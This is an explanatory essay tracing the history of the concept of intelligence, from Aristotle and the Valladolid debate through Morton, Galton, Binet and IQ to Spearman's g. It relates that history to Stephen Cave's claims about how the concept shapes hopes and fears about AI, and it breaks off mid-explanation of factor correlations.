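# The history of the concept of intelligence and its influence on ideas about artificial general intelligence

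## The claim that intelligence is a value-laden concept

People use the word "intelligent" as praise, psychologists study intelligence, and the field of artificial intelligence (AI) is named after it. From the late nineteenth century onward, psychologists tried to measure intelligence, and many of them used the results to rank races, classes and sexes. Historians know this well, but it rarely came up in discussions of AI until Stephen Cave, a philosopher who directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, tried to connect the two subjects. AI researchers had worked hard to define intelligence; *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) instead examines what people have used the concept for.

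Cave argues that people have repeatedly used the concept of intelligence to justify the power of men over women, of Europeans over the peoples they colonised, and of the educated over those who work with their hands. He traces the argument back to Plato and Aristotle. It is usually a right-to-rule claim, meaning a claim that greater mental ability entitles a person to govern others. Cave concludes that this history has left the concept "highly value-laden", and that the old values still influence what people hope for and fear from AI.

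The history of intelligence involves two enterprises older than AI, psychometrics and eugenics. Psychometrics is the measurement of mental abilities and traits by tests and statistics, and its best-known product is the IQ test. Eugenics is the programme of improving human heredity by controlling who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton named it in 1883 and called it "the science of improving stock". Several of the psychologists who popularised intelligence testing in the United States belonged to the eugenics movement. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks, but *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that there is no agreed definition. OpenAI, for instance, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable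 work". Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest.

Cave proposes five effects on the debate about AI. Writers on AI assume that intelligence matters most in human affairs and credit it with all of civilisation's achievements. This reverence for raw brilliance also helps to keep women and African Americans out of the technology industry, because people associate brilliance with White men. Intelligence has been linked for centuries with technology and the mastery of nature, which encourages people to hope that AI will find technical solutions to problems such as climate change. Because intelligence has long been the mark of the professional class, public worry about automation focuses on lawyers and journalists, although people who are already marginalised are more likely to be harmed. And people in a culture that has long equated intelligence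 with dominance readily believe that superintelligent machines would enslave their makers.

These are hypotheses, and Cave mostly presents them that way. He calls them "lines of enquiry" and says he assumes the history still informs beliefs today. He cites studies that found people associating race with degrees of intelligence, among them American college students and Dutch teachers. These studies are decent evidence that the stereotypes survive, but they do not show whether the stereotypes shape anyone's forecasts about AI. The claim about the technology industry has the most direct support. Cave cites a 2015 study by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues, which found fewer women and African Americans in the American academic disciplines that most prize brilliance. Computer science is among the disciplines that stress it. But the study covers university subjects, and Cave has to extend its findings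 to companies by argument.

Cave also makes two concessions that readers on both sides tend to overlook. He writes that some people's use of the concept to further an ideology "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", and he takes no position on the science of general intelligence. He also doesn't want to abandon the word, a suggestion he calls "quixotic". *Stephen Cave contemplates "Intelligence as Ideology"* (Parrish and McNeil, 2019) reports that in a talk the year before the paper, he asked his audience only to use the concept carefully and to consider whether a given use of it reinforces privilege. Somebody could therefore accept every historical claim in the paper and still give IQ tests and call machines intelligent.

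### Thick concepts

Cave has in mind what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Väyrynen, 2016) gives kind, courageous, tactful, selfish, boorish and cruel as examples. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, express approval or disapproval with almost no description.

Calling someone cruel both describes and condemns him. If a woman says that her neighbour is cruel to his dog, she means that he makes the dog suffer and either enjoys it or does not care. If it turns out that the dog was howling because he was pulling a thorn from its paw, her description was false and she ought to take the word back. But she has also condemned him, and she does not need to add that cruelty is bad.

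Calling a pupil intelligent both describes and praises the pupil. The description, for example that the pupil learns quickly or solves unfamiliar problems, can be mistaken. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) compares "intelligent" with "open-minded", which both describes how someone responds to evidence and approves of it, and with "health". The paper is about intelligence as a matter of degree, where one person can have more of it than another. It sets aside the sense that marks a difference in kind, as when people ask whether there is intelligent life on other planets.

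The comparison with health, which recurs in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), makes the claim that intelligence is value-laden somewhat less damaging, since hardly anyone thinks medicine is unscientific because health is good to have. But the boundaries of a thick concept are hard to settle. Somebody has to decide which abilities count as intelligence, and measurement alone cannot decide this. Gigerenzer (2022), in *The Idea of a Peculiarly Female Intelligence*, describes how Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who adapted the first French intelligence test for American use, removed some questions and balanced the rest so that girls and boys had the same average score. The discarded questions ended up in a personality scale of masculinity and femininity. Equal averages may well have been the right choice, but choosing them meant deciding what intelligence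 should include. Some psychologists hope to avoid such choices by studying only g, a general factor that they extract from the correlations among tests, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can separate the values from a thick concept at all.

Cave sometimes goes further than calling intelligence a thick concept. In *Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he wrote that calling someone intelligent or not is "always also a judgment on what they are permitted to do". This does not follow from the fact that "intelligent" is a term of praise. One can praise a violinist's ear or a firefighter's courage without thinking that either person should govern. If "intelligent" does suggest authority, it must be because of how people have used the word, and showing this requires historical evidence.

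### Three charges against the concept

Critics often conflate three charges: that the concept of intelligence contains a value judgement, that its measures are biased, and that people have used the concept for bad ends. Any one of these could be true even if the other two were false.

Bias is a fault in a test rather than in the concept of intelligence. During the First World War the US Army gave intelligence tests to about 1.75 million men, and one question, as Gigerenzer recounts, asked in which of four cities a company made the Overland car. A recent immigrant could be as quick-witted as the other men and not know the answer. A better question would fix that fault without changing the concept, but even a test with no such faults would measure something that people prize.

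Defenders of testing mostly respond to the charge of bias, and they have a case. Lubinski (2025), a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, holds that no field in the behavioural sciences is at once so effective in practice and so maligned as the measurement of human abilities. Such practical success is a serious reply to anyone who thinks the tests measure nothing, but it does not answer the claim that intelligence is a value-laden concept. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li observe that psychologists defend IQ tests by showing that the scores predict health, schooling and success at work, which are worth predicting because people care about them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also warn that predictions can be self-fulfilling, since a school that gives its low scorers fewer resources will help to produce the poor results that their scores predicted.

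The misuse of a test is a separate problem. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised their test in Paris in 1905 to identify children who needed special schooling, and to keep children who were only unruly out of it. Terman held that the test measured something largely inherited, and advocated sterilising people with low scores. Simon, who outlived Binet, protested at how psychologists in England and the United States were using the test. A critic can object to Terman's policy without deciding whether the test was accurate, because a perfectly accurate test would have served the policy better.

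Keeping the charges apart shows a weakness in Cave's argument. He says that the value-ladenness of intelligence "stems from" its use in justifying hierarchies. Taken literally, this seems wrong. People would value quick learning and sound judgement even if Galton had never lived, because these qualities help anybody to succeed. "Health" is also a thick concept, and no ruling class had to make it one. The history may still explain why people came to rate intelligence so far above other qualities, and why they attach authority to having a lot of it. Cave has better evidence for this. He notes that eighteenth-century writers put industriousness and frugality first, and that even Galton thought achievement took zeal and hard work as well as ability.

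### How recent the modern concept is

People have always noticed that some people are mentally quicker than others, but the idea that everyone has a measurable amount of one general mental ability is much more recent. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, calls it "a brashly modern notion", quoting the historian of science Lorraine Daston.

The older vocabulary described a faculty that a creature either has or lacks. Greek philosophers wrote of *nous*, roughly the mind's power to grasp truths, and medieval scholars translated this into Latin as *intellectus*. Bacon, Hobbes, Locke and Hume preferred "understanding" in English because they disliked the theories of the soul associated with the Latin term. Descartes, whom Kabbach quotes at length, argued in 1637 that even the most dull-witted people can put words together to make their thoughts known and that no other animal can,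 so his argument did not depend on how clever a person was.

When earlier writers did discuss mental differences, they tended to write of faculties or talents, in the plural. Carson's *The Measure of Merit*, a history of ideas about merit in France and the United States between 1750 and 1940, traces how Americans gradually embraced the IQ version of intelligence. Cave quotes Carson's remark that until the late nineteenth century the word "remained largely in the backwaters of English-language discourse". Malabou's *Morphing intelligence* (2019) likewise begins its history of intelligence with the birth of experimental psychology.

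In *Weibliche Intelligenz* ("Female Intelligence"), a lecture from the late 1980s, Daston uses two books to date the change from many separate mental faculties to a single intelligence. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid treated perception, memory, abstraction, judgement, reason and taste as separate faculties common to all normal human beings. By the time Herbert Spencer published *Principles of Psychology* in 1855, these faculties had merged under the heading of intelligence, and differences between individuals, races and the sexes had become a subject of passionate interest. Spencer still thought of intelligence as something close to knowledge, which a person builds up from experience, rather than as an inborn capacity. According to Daston, people began to think of it as a continuous, measurable quantity only late in the nineteenth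 century.

These dates affect how much of the blame belongs to eugenics. Gigerenzer attributes the move from many faculties to one intelligence mainly to Galton's interpretation of evolution, his fascination with measurement and his eugenics, not to any experiment. Cave gives a similar account in an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, and puts the turning point at Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, after which small inherited differences suddenly seemed to matter. But Spencer had merged the faculties before either Darwin's book (1859) or Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869) came out. Galton seems to have taken an existing concept of a single intelligence and used it to rank people on a scale of inherited ability. This still supports Cave's criticism, but it makes the single concept a little older than the eugenics movement.

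The older sense persisted. Kabbach argues that when the mathematician Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines can think, he was using "intelligence" for a capacity that human beings share, much as Descartes had used "reason". Superintelligence, however, makes sense only if intelligence comes in degrees, because nothing can greatly exceed human beings in a faculty that a creature simply has or lacks.

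Although the graded conception of intelligence is recent, Cave begins with Plato and Aristotle. He counts earlier ideas as relatives of intelligence when they refer to higher mental faculties and allow for degrees. This rule is reasonable, but its application to particular cases is debatable. Daston stresses, for example, that reason for the Greeks included the power to govern one's own appetites, so it had a moral side that an IQ score lacks. When a Greek philosopher said that the more rational should rule, he was partly talking about self-control.

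## Greater mental ability as a reason to rule others

Few defenders of the right-to-rule claim spelled it out completely, but most versions rest on four premises:

1. People differ in their ability to reason.
2. They differ by nature, and not because of their schooling or circumstances.
3. People who reason better govern better, to the benefit even of those who must obey them.
4. Whoever would govern better is entitled to govern, whether or not the others consent.

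The conclusion is that the better reasoners may govern everyone else without asking them. The first three premises are broadly factual, so evidence could count for or against them. The fourth is a moral claim, and no discovery about people's minds could establish it. For example, a patient may accept that her surgeon understands her illness far better than she does and still insist that he wait for her consent.

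### Aristotle and Plato

Aristotle argued in the first book of his *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He compared slavery to the soul's rule over the body and reason's rule over the appetites, where it would be harmful for the lower part to rule. Tame animals, he added, are better off under human beings, who keep them alive. He concluded that where people differ as widely as soul and body, or as human beings and animals, the lower sort are better off with a master. In his view, a natural slave has enough reason to "apprehend" a principle but not to have one of his own, and can carry out with his body what his master foresees with his mind.

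Aristotle included the rule of men over women among his examples but did not argue for it. Later in the same book he wrote that the slave has no faculty of deliberation at all, that the child's is immature, and that the woman has one "but it is without authority". He did not explain what her deliberation lacks authority over. If he meant only that men ignore it, he was describing Greek households rather than women's minds.

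Aristotle said that ruler and subject differ in kind, not only by degree, so Cave is not quite right that he justified the social order by "gradations of mental aptitude". Aristotle had good reason to insist on a difference in kind, because on a continuous scale no particular point would separate the free from the slaves, and every free man would have to worry about meeting someone cleverer. He was not consistent, though, since a few lines later he wrote that everyone has the parts of the soul "in different degrees".

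Aristotle also reported that some people thought slavery was contrary to nature and existed only by law, and that many jurists objected to the rule that captives belong to the victors. He conceded a good deal to them. He wrote that nature means to give slaves and free men different bodies but often fails, that nobody can see the beauty of a soul, and that good parents do not always have good children. He also accepted that some people were slaves only because of law and force, and that they and their masters had no common interest. These concessions leave an owner with no reliable way to tell whether the man he owns is a natural slave. Aristotle wrote that people wanted slaves because they needed the labor, and that masters would not need them if a shuttle could weave by itself.

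Plato, Aristotle's teacher, was describing the few people who should hold office, whereas Aristotle was describing a large class of people whom others could own. The philosopher-king of Plato's *Republic* has a good memory and learns quickly, but he is also, in the translation Cave quotes, "noble, gracious, the friend of truth". Cave adds that Plato's proposal was radical for its time and that Aristotle was in effect defending the arrangements he lived under.

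### The debate at Valladolid

Cave describes a break in the tradition of making this argument. He writes that for most of the next two thousand years, Christians valued piety above mental ability, and rulers appealed to divine or inherited right. John Stuart Mill similarly wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that the rulers of earlier times took their authority from inheritance or conquest.

Cave dates the revival of Aristotle's argument to the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers and Europeans wanted to justify their colonies. But in Spain, writers were already using Aristotle to justify slavery in the Americas by 1512, according to Columbia College's *The New World*, a selection of texts with an introduction. Spanish colonists held *encomiendas*, grants that let them put the local people to forced labour. In 1542 the Crown's New Laws declared the Indigenous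 peoples free and forbade anyone to enslave them. In April 1550 Charles V halted the conquests, according to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*. That August a panel of theologians and officials met in Valladolid to hear two scholars argue over whether war was a just way to spread Christianity.

Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who translated Aristotle's *Politics*, defended natural slavery in a dialogue of 1544. His spokesman, Democrates, says that people who "surpass the rest in prudence and talent" are natural masters, and that people who are slow to understand are natural slaves, however strong they are. He adds that if the slaves refuse to obey, their natural masters may make war on them.

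Sepúlveda still had to show that the peoples of the Americas were slow to understand, although the Mexicans had cities, commerce and elected kings. He answered that these proved only that the Mexicans were not "bears or monkeys". He also took their institutions as evidence that they were born for slavery, because they obeyed their kings willingly. He dismissed their craftsmanship by arguing that birds and spiders also make things no human can copy, and he counted what they lacked, such as writing, against them.

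Leopold, the other speaker in the dialogue, objects with the case of a kingdom inherited by a prince less wise than his younger brothers, and asks whether the wisest brother should rule instead. Democrates agrees that in principle he should, but says that the upheaval might do more harm than the bad king, just as a doctor may leave a patient in poor health because the cure could kill him. Sepúlveda did not apply the same caution to the Americas, where he supported a war of conquest.

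Sepúlveda's opponent was Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had first gone to the West Indies in 1502. In his reply, known as *In Defense of the Indians*, Las Casas first disputed the facts. He argued that the Indians had kingdoms, judges and laws, some of them better than Spain's, and that they learned the liberal arts easily. He pointed out that Aristotle had distinguished barbarians who cannot govern themselves from barbarians who have lawful governments. He then reminded Sepúlveda that the Romans had thought the Spaniards barbaric and wild, and asked whether this had entitled the Romans to divide the people of Spain among themselves and send them to the mines.

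Las Casas then supposed, for the sake of argument, that the Indians were dull. He wrote that this would make no difference, because "not even a truly wise man may force an ignorant barbarian to submit". He argued that natural law obliges people to be virtuous, yet nobody may punish a man for vices that harm no one else. In the same way, a person might do well to follow someone wiser, but the wiser person may not compel him. This denies the fourth premise, so Sepúlveda's conclusion has no support even if he was right about everything else.

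Las Casas's views fell short of modern egalitarianism. He accepted that natural slaves existed somewhere, and he thought the Indians should govern themselves except when it came to instruction in the Catholic faith. According to a Macmillan world history textbook, his side portrayed the Indians as innocent and rational children who needed protection and tutelage. Braggoscope's *The Valladolid Debate* (2020) notes that for some time he also argued for importing African slaves. The panel declared no winner.

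### Women and the gift of reason

Sepúlveda wrote that the Indians were as inferior to the Spanish "as children to adults, or women to men". He expected his readers to take the inferiority of women for granted, as Aristotle had. In 1792 the English writer Mary Wollstonecraft argued against this line of thought in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. She dedicated the book to the French statesman Talleyrand, who had remarked that no abstract principle could explain why one half of humanity shut the other half out of government.

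Wollstonecraft mainly attacked the idea that the difference between men and women was natural. She thought women seemed frivolous because men had denied them education and freedom and rewarded them for being pretty. She also argued that women were not proved inferior by the fact that men had always ruled them. A few people have always ruled the many, she observed, and kings as a group have had less ability and virtue than the same number of ordinary people. Men had submitted to these kings because the kings were stronger, so a courtier's submission did not prove that he was inferior to his king.

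She also challenged men's right to settle the matter alone. "Who made man the exclusive judge," she asked, if women share the gift of reason? She argued that it was inconsistent for men who demanded to judge their own happiness to subjugate women, even if they sincerely believed it was for the women's good.

But Wollstonecraft still partly tied authority to reason. She wrote that she would submit to another person's reason, though not to a man as such, and that some women govern their husbands because "intellect will always govern". That last remark is closer to a claim about who will in fact prevail. She mostly objected to the belief that only men had reason, and someone who accepted all her arguments could still have favoured rule by the cleverest people of both sexes.

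### Natural aristocracy and the need for consent

Cave sees the "natural aristocracy" of the American republicans as a step in the revival of Aristotle's argument. The phrase comes from a letter Thomas Jefferson wrote to John Adams in October 1813. Jefferson distinguished an artificial aristocracy of wealth and birth from a natural one of "virtue and talents", and thought the best government was the one that most reliably put the natural aristocrats into office. He had once drafted a bill to find them, which would have given every small district a free school and sent the most promising pupils on to higher schools and then to university at public expense.

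Jefferson thought that able people govern better, but he wanted citizens to choose them in free elections, held often enough to remove bad officeholders. A talented man who lost had no claim to office, so Jefferson's idea of a natural aristocracy did not give able people a right to rule. However, the voters did not include women or the people Jefferson held in slavery.

Adams was more suspicious than Jefferson. In his reply that November, he counted as a talent anything that wins votes, including beauty, wealth, height and a famous father. He guessed that among any hundred men with equal votes, 25 would control 50 of the votes, and he considered each of those 25 an aristocrat, whether his influence came from learning, cunning or good company. He therefore doubted that politics would separate the wise from the merely impressive. He would trust neither kind of aristocrat with unlimited power,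 and compared this to the legal rule that even a saint may not testify in his own cause.

Jefferson had already rejected the racial form of the right-to-rule claim. Henri Grégoire, a French bishop, had sent him a book about the writings of Black authors as evidence against Jefferson's published doubts about Black people's abilities. Jefferson replied on 25 February 1809 that he hoped to see those doubts refuted, and that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's persons or property. Like Las Casas, Jefferson saw that the argument fails even if the claims about ability are true.

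In a private letter to the poet Joel Barlow that October, Jefferson called his reply to Grégoire "a very soft answer" and mocked the bishop's credulity. He also wrote that Benjamin Banneker, a Black astronomer and almanac maker, had a mind "of very common stature indeed". So he probably never gave up his doubts. The Newton example still holds, because it was meant for the case in which the doubts were justified. But Jefferson went on owning people after writing it, which suggests that he did not need the right-to-rule claim to keep slaves.

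Abraham Lincoln argued in *Notes Regarding Slavery*, probably from 1854, that if superior intellect entitles whites to enslave Black people, it also entitles "the first man you meet, with an intellect superior to your own" to enslave you. Aristotle had avoided this difficulty by insisting on a difference in kind. A slaveholder who replied that he was comparing races, not individuals, would be claiming authority over some people cleverer than himself on the basis of other white people's intelligence. In a second fragment, Lincoln answered the view that some men are too ignorant to share in government by saying that a system that excludes them will keep them ignorant.

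### Mill's exception for "barbarians"

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the person's own good. But he excluded children from this principle, along with whole societies that he thought were still in their "nonage", or childhood. He wrote that despotism is "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aims to improve them and succeeds. Mill worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

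Mill did not think the difference was natural. He held that a people became fit for liberty once free discussion could improve them, and that his readers' nations had reached that point long ago. His examples of good despots were Akbar, a Mughal emperor of India, and Charlemagne, who ruled Europeans. Mill thus dropped the second premise and kept a temporary version of the conclusion. In the passage known as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, from another essay, he was harsher. He wrote that barbarians' minds were "not capable of so great an effort" as keeping to rules, and that barbarians had no rights as a nation except to treatment that would fit them to become one. He asked whether Gaul and Spain would really have been better off outside the Roman Empire. Las Casas had used the Roman conquest of Spain to argue the opposite.

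Mill's position has a practical weakness, because under a despotism the despot decides when a people has grown up and has every reason to say that it hasn't yet. Adams's point about testifying in one's own cause applies here. Rudyard Kipling's 1899 poem "The White Man's Burden" described colonised peoples as "Half-devil and half-child". The comparison with children ought to imply that foreign rule will end, but it doesn't specify when.

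### How machines became evidence of superior minds

Aristotle had admitted that nobody can see a soul, so anyone who wanted to rank peoples by their minds needed a visible sign. By the nineteenth century, many Europeans were using machinery as that sign. The historian Michael Adas traced this change in a 1989 book and discussed it in a 2013 interview, Empire Studies' *Machines as the Measure of Men*.

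Before about 1750, Adas explains, machines would not have been very good evidence of European superiority. The Chinese had invented guns, the Turks excelled at siege artillery until the end of the seventeenth century, and European visitors were often in awe of Asian cities and farming. Industrialisation then opened an obvious gap. When the British built railways in India in the 1850s, many European observers took them as the main symbol of a superiority that was "material as well as moral". They treated the locomotive as evidence of European science, and the science as evidence of the mental ability of Europeans in general. They played down what Europe had taken from other peoples in mathematics, ship design and navigation. Cave quotes Adas on the clergyman Frederic Farrar, who held that "primitive peoples" had not added "one iota" to the world's knowledge. Victorians used such judgements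 to excuse even the extermination of the Tasmanians.

A society's technology is poor evidence of its members' intelligence. Some engineers designed locomotives using knowledge that many people had built up over centuries, and the average colonial official could no more have designed one than the average Indian farmer could. The standard also kept changing. Sepúlveda had refused to count skilled handiwork as a sign of intelligence, but three centuries later Europeans treated skilled manufacture as the best sign. When the Japanese quickly mastered Western technology, racial theorists had trouble fitting them into their hierarchies, and Theodore Roosevelt mused that they might be regarded as "white" Asians.

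The First World War weakened the argument that Europe's machines proved its greater mental ability. In *Contested Hegemony* (2004), Adas describes how four years of mechanised slaughter led African and Asian writers and political leaders to attack the idea that Europe had a mission to civilise them. By then, some Europeans had long since turned to skull measurement and other supposedly direct measures of the mind.

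### Whether conquest depended on the argument

Europeans gained their colonies through practical advantages rather than argument. Adas cites research finding that Native American allies and Old World diseases, plants and animals did more than Spanish weapons to bring down the American empires. Europeans later relied on railways, telegraphs and armies recruited mostly from colonised peoples. But they might still have needed a justification before they were willing to use these advantages.

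The Spanish case suggests that rulers did not need to claim greater mental ability to justify their rule. The Pope had granted Spain its protectorate in 1493, long before Sepúlveda wrote. Sepúlveda also had other grounds for war, including forced conversion and the punishment of offences against natural law, according to Lehigh University's *New Spain*. His character Leopold complains that the conquerors wanted only gold and silver. And when the New Laws declared Indigenous people free, ships were already bringing enslaved Africans to the colonies. Mill offered a general explanation in *On Liberty*. He wrote that wherever one class dominates another, much of the country's morality grows out of the dominant class's interests and its feeling of superiority, and he gave planters and slaves, and men and women, as examples.

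Still, Charles V did stop the conquests while scholars debated them, which suggests he cared whether they were justified. The argument from mental ability probably mattered more once a colony existed. A colonial government that thought its subjects were not mentally ready to govern themselves could deny them self-government indefinitely and consider this a kindness.

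## How intelligence became one measurable quantity

### Morton's skulls

Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, began collecting human skulls in 1830 and had nearly a thousand when he died in 1851. He wanted to know whether God had created the human races separately, and he compared them by the volume of the braincase, a proxy for brain size. For *Crania Americana* (1839) he measured how much white pepper seed each skull held. The skulls he called Caucasian averaged 87 cubic inches, the Native American ones 80 and the African ones 78. Seed packs down unevenly, so he later switched to lead shot. The Caucasian skulls still had the largest average volume in his final catalogue of 1849. *The fault in his seeds* (Mitchell, 2018) recounts how such figures served as a scientific case for White superiority and for slavery.

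The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made Morton a famous example of unconscious bias in a 1978 article and his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. Gould noticed that the switch from seed to shot had raised the averages unequally, by 5.4 cubic inches for Africans, 2.2 for Native Americans and 1.8 for Caucasians. He reasoned that if seed were only imprecise, all the averages should have risen by about the same amount. He suspected that Morton had unknowingly pressed the seed down harder in White skulls.

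Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose volumes Morton had published. They found only seven clear errors, which did not favour White skulls. They also found mistakes in Gould's calculations. Gould had raised Morton's 1839 average for Native Americans from about 80 to 84 by leaving out 34 skulls from peoples with few skulls in the sample, though his own rule should have kept six of them. Lewis and colleagues concluded that Gould was more biased than Morton, and newspapers reported that they had debunked Gould.

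The remeasurement could not have debunked Gould's main argument, however, because it checked Morton's shot measurements, which Gould had accepted as accurate and relied on. *Morton, Gould, and Bias* (Weisberg and Paul, 2016) and *Gould on Morton, Redux* (Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta, 2015) both make this point. Kaplan and colleagues also tested the suggestion that random error in the seed measurements had produced the gap. They repeatedly drew 18 skulls at random from the Native American skulls that Morton had measured with both seed and shot, and far fewer than 1% of the draws showed a rise of over 5 cubic inches.

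Mitchell then found some of the missing seed measurements, handwritten in Morton's own copy of his 1840 catalogue. For these skulls, the switch to shot added 1.9 cubic inches to the African average and 3.4 to the Caucasian average, the reverse of what Gould's theory predicts. Mitchell also offers a more likely explanation for Gould's figures. Morton had borrowed many skulls in 1839 and never remeasured them, so Gould was comparing the seed average of 29 African skulls with the shot average of 18. The new data include five African skulls, too few to clear Morton completely, but nobody now has good evidence that he packed the seed unfairly.

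Even perfect measurements would not have supported Morton's ranking. Kaplan and colleagues point out that he measured whatever skulls people sent him and sorted them into groups that make little biological sense, so we can't learn anything about races from his averages or Gould's corrected ones. The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had published a similar study of 248 skulls in 1836. The averages of his data, like Morton's, put Caucasians first and Africans last, but Tiedemann never calculated them. He looked at how widely the ranges overlapped, concluded that Africans were in no way intellectually inferior to Europeans, and condemned the slave trade. Neither Tiedemann nor Morton explained his choice of statistic. Gould was probably wrong about the seeds, but he was right that Morton's beliefs about race shaped his conclusions.

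### Galton's grades of ability

Francis Galton ranked people by their achievements. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he argued that people inherit their natural abilities, and he graded those abilities with the bell-shaped normal curve. Astronomers had used this curve to describe observational errors. Kabbach describes how the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet applied it to human beings, treating the average man as the ideal and everyone else as a deviation from it. Galton was far more interested in the exceptional people at the top.

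Galton divided the curve into equal steps of ability, with classes A to G above the average. About one man in 16 belonged to class C and one in 4,300 to class F, so he could grade men by their rarity without testing anybody. In the chapter on race, reprinted in *Francis Galton* on Theories of Race, he counted 14 illustrious Athenians in the century after 530 BC. He estimated that 45,000 free-born men of that century had lived past fifty, so about one in 3,200 was illustrious, which corresponds roughly to class F. But he thought these men were as able as modern Englishmen some two grades higher. He concluded that the average Athenian had been nearly two grades abler than the average Englishman, and by similar reasoning he placed Africans about two grades below the English.

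This method measures opportunity as well as ability. Galton left the 400,000 slaves of Attica out of his count, though their labour gave free men the time to write plays and command fleets. He conceded that the achievements of Black and White Americans would be a fair comparison only if Black Americans had suffered "no social disabilities", but then used what he called "much rougher data". He also argued that White travellers in Africa seldom met a chief whom they felt to be "the better man", which relied on the travellers' own judgement.

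Galton's scale did have one mathematically sound consequence, which helps to explain his enthusiasm for eugenics. On a normal curve, a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people at the top. He calculated that if the average rose by one grade, the number of men as able as the eminent men of his day would increase from 233 to 2,423 in a million.

Galton later tried to measure intelligence directly. *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level* (Minton, 1998) describes him as the first to do so and explains that he tested the senses because he believed people who could make finer sensory distinctions were more intelligent.

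### Binet's scale and his warnings

The French psychologist Alfred Binet thought testing the senses was a waste of time. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, observed that Helen Keller was blind and deaf yet very intelligent. He also gave little weight to memory, having met a girl whose memory far exceeded his own but who was otherwise severely backward. He cared instead about judgement, or good sense.

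Binet and Simon arranged short tests in order of difficulty. In the first test, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In the fourth, the child had to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood by sight. An examination took at most twenty minutes and required no reading or writing. Binet wanted it to replace the usual practice, in which doctors listened to the parents and hardly looked at the child. Some parents had reason to mislead the doctor because they wanted the free board and lodging that an institution offered. According to Crump Lab's *Intelligence Testing*, an online university textbook, Binet also worried that normal children were ending up in institutions by mistake.

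Binet set strict limits on what a result meant. It described the child's present state, but did not predict the child's future or show whether the backwardness was inborn or curable. He also warned examiners not to record scores without noting how the child had behaved. He wrote that the scale, strictly speaking, "does not permit the measure of the intelligence". It only ranked children, since levels of intelligence cannot be added together as lengths can.

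He then weakened this last warning by adding that, for practical purposes, the ordering was "equivalent to a measure". He also said that he was testing "natural intelligence" apart from schooling, which is hard to reconcile with his refusal to separate inborn from acquired backwardness. So some of what his successors read into his scale came from him. But he firmly opposed the idea that intelligence is fixed. In a 1909 passage quoted by Today in Science History, he called it a "brutal pessimism" that was "founded on nothing".

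### From mental age to IQ

Binet and Simon later grouped their tests by the age at which children normally pass them, which gave each child a mental age. At first, psychologists subtracted the child's actual age from this. But a gap of two years means more at five than at twelve, so in 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing the mental age by the actual age. Lewis Terman multiplied the result by 100 in his 1916 American revision, the Stanford–Binet:

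IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

A ten-year-old who passes the tests that a typical twelve-year-old passes has a mental age of twelve and an IQ of 100 × 12 / 10 = 120. A five-year-old with a mental age of three and a twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten are both two years behind, but the five-year-old scores 60 and the twelve-year-old scores 83.

In *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, Stern explained that he had introduced the quotient to find "a kind of intellectual constant" that would stay the same as a child grew. The quotient was meant to describe something lasting about the child, whereas Binet's scale had described the child on a particular day. Dividing by age cannot establish whether a child's IQ does stay the same, which requires evidence.

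The ratio also doesn't work for adults, because performance on the tests stops rising with age at some point. If mental age levelled off at 16, an average woman of 32 would have an IQ of 50. Modern tests therefore compare people with others of their own age. Mensa's *What is IQ?* describes the result as a standard score, with the average set at 100. Most tests now count 15 points for each standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If people of a certain age average 50 correct answers with a standard deviation of 10, someone who gets 60 is one standard deviation above the average and has an IQ of 115.

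A modern IQ is therefore no longer a quotient, and it gives a person's position in a group instead of an amount of anything. An IQ of 140 does not mean that a person has twice as much intelligence as someone with an IQ of 70. If everyone became equally better at the tests, psychologists would recalibrate them so that the average stayed at 100.

### Spearman's general factor

An IQ combines a person's performance on quite different tasks into one number. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman gave a reason to think such a total is meaningful when he found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A correlation measures the strength of this tendency, and is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. Spearman proposed that each score depends partly on a general factor, g, which all the tests share, and partly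 on something specific to that test.

Suppose four tests depend on g to different degrees. Their loadings, meaning their correlations with g, are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series, 0.6 for shape puzzles and 0.5 for remembering digits. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. For vocabulary and number series, it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

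| | Number series | Shape puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles | | | 0.30 |

There are three ways to split the four tests into two pairs. For each split, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other gives 0.168 (0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42). The three products must be equal because each one multiplies the same four loadings.

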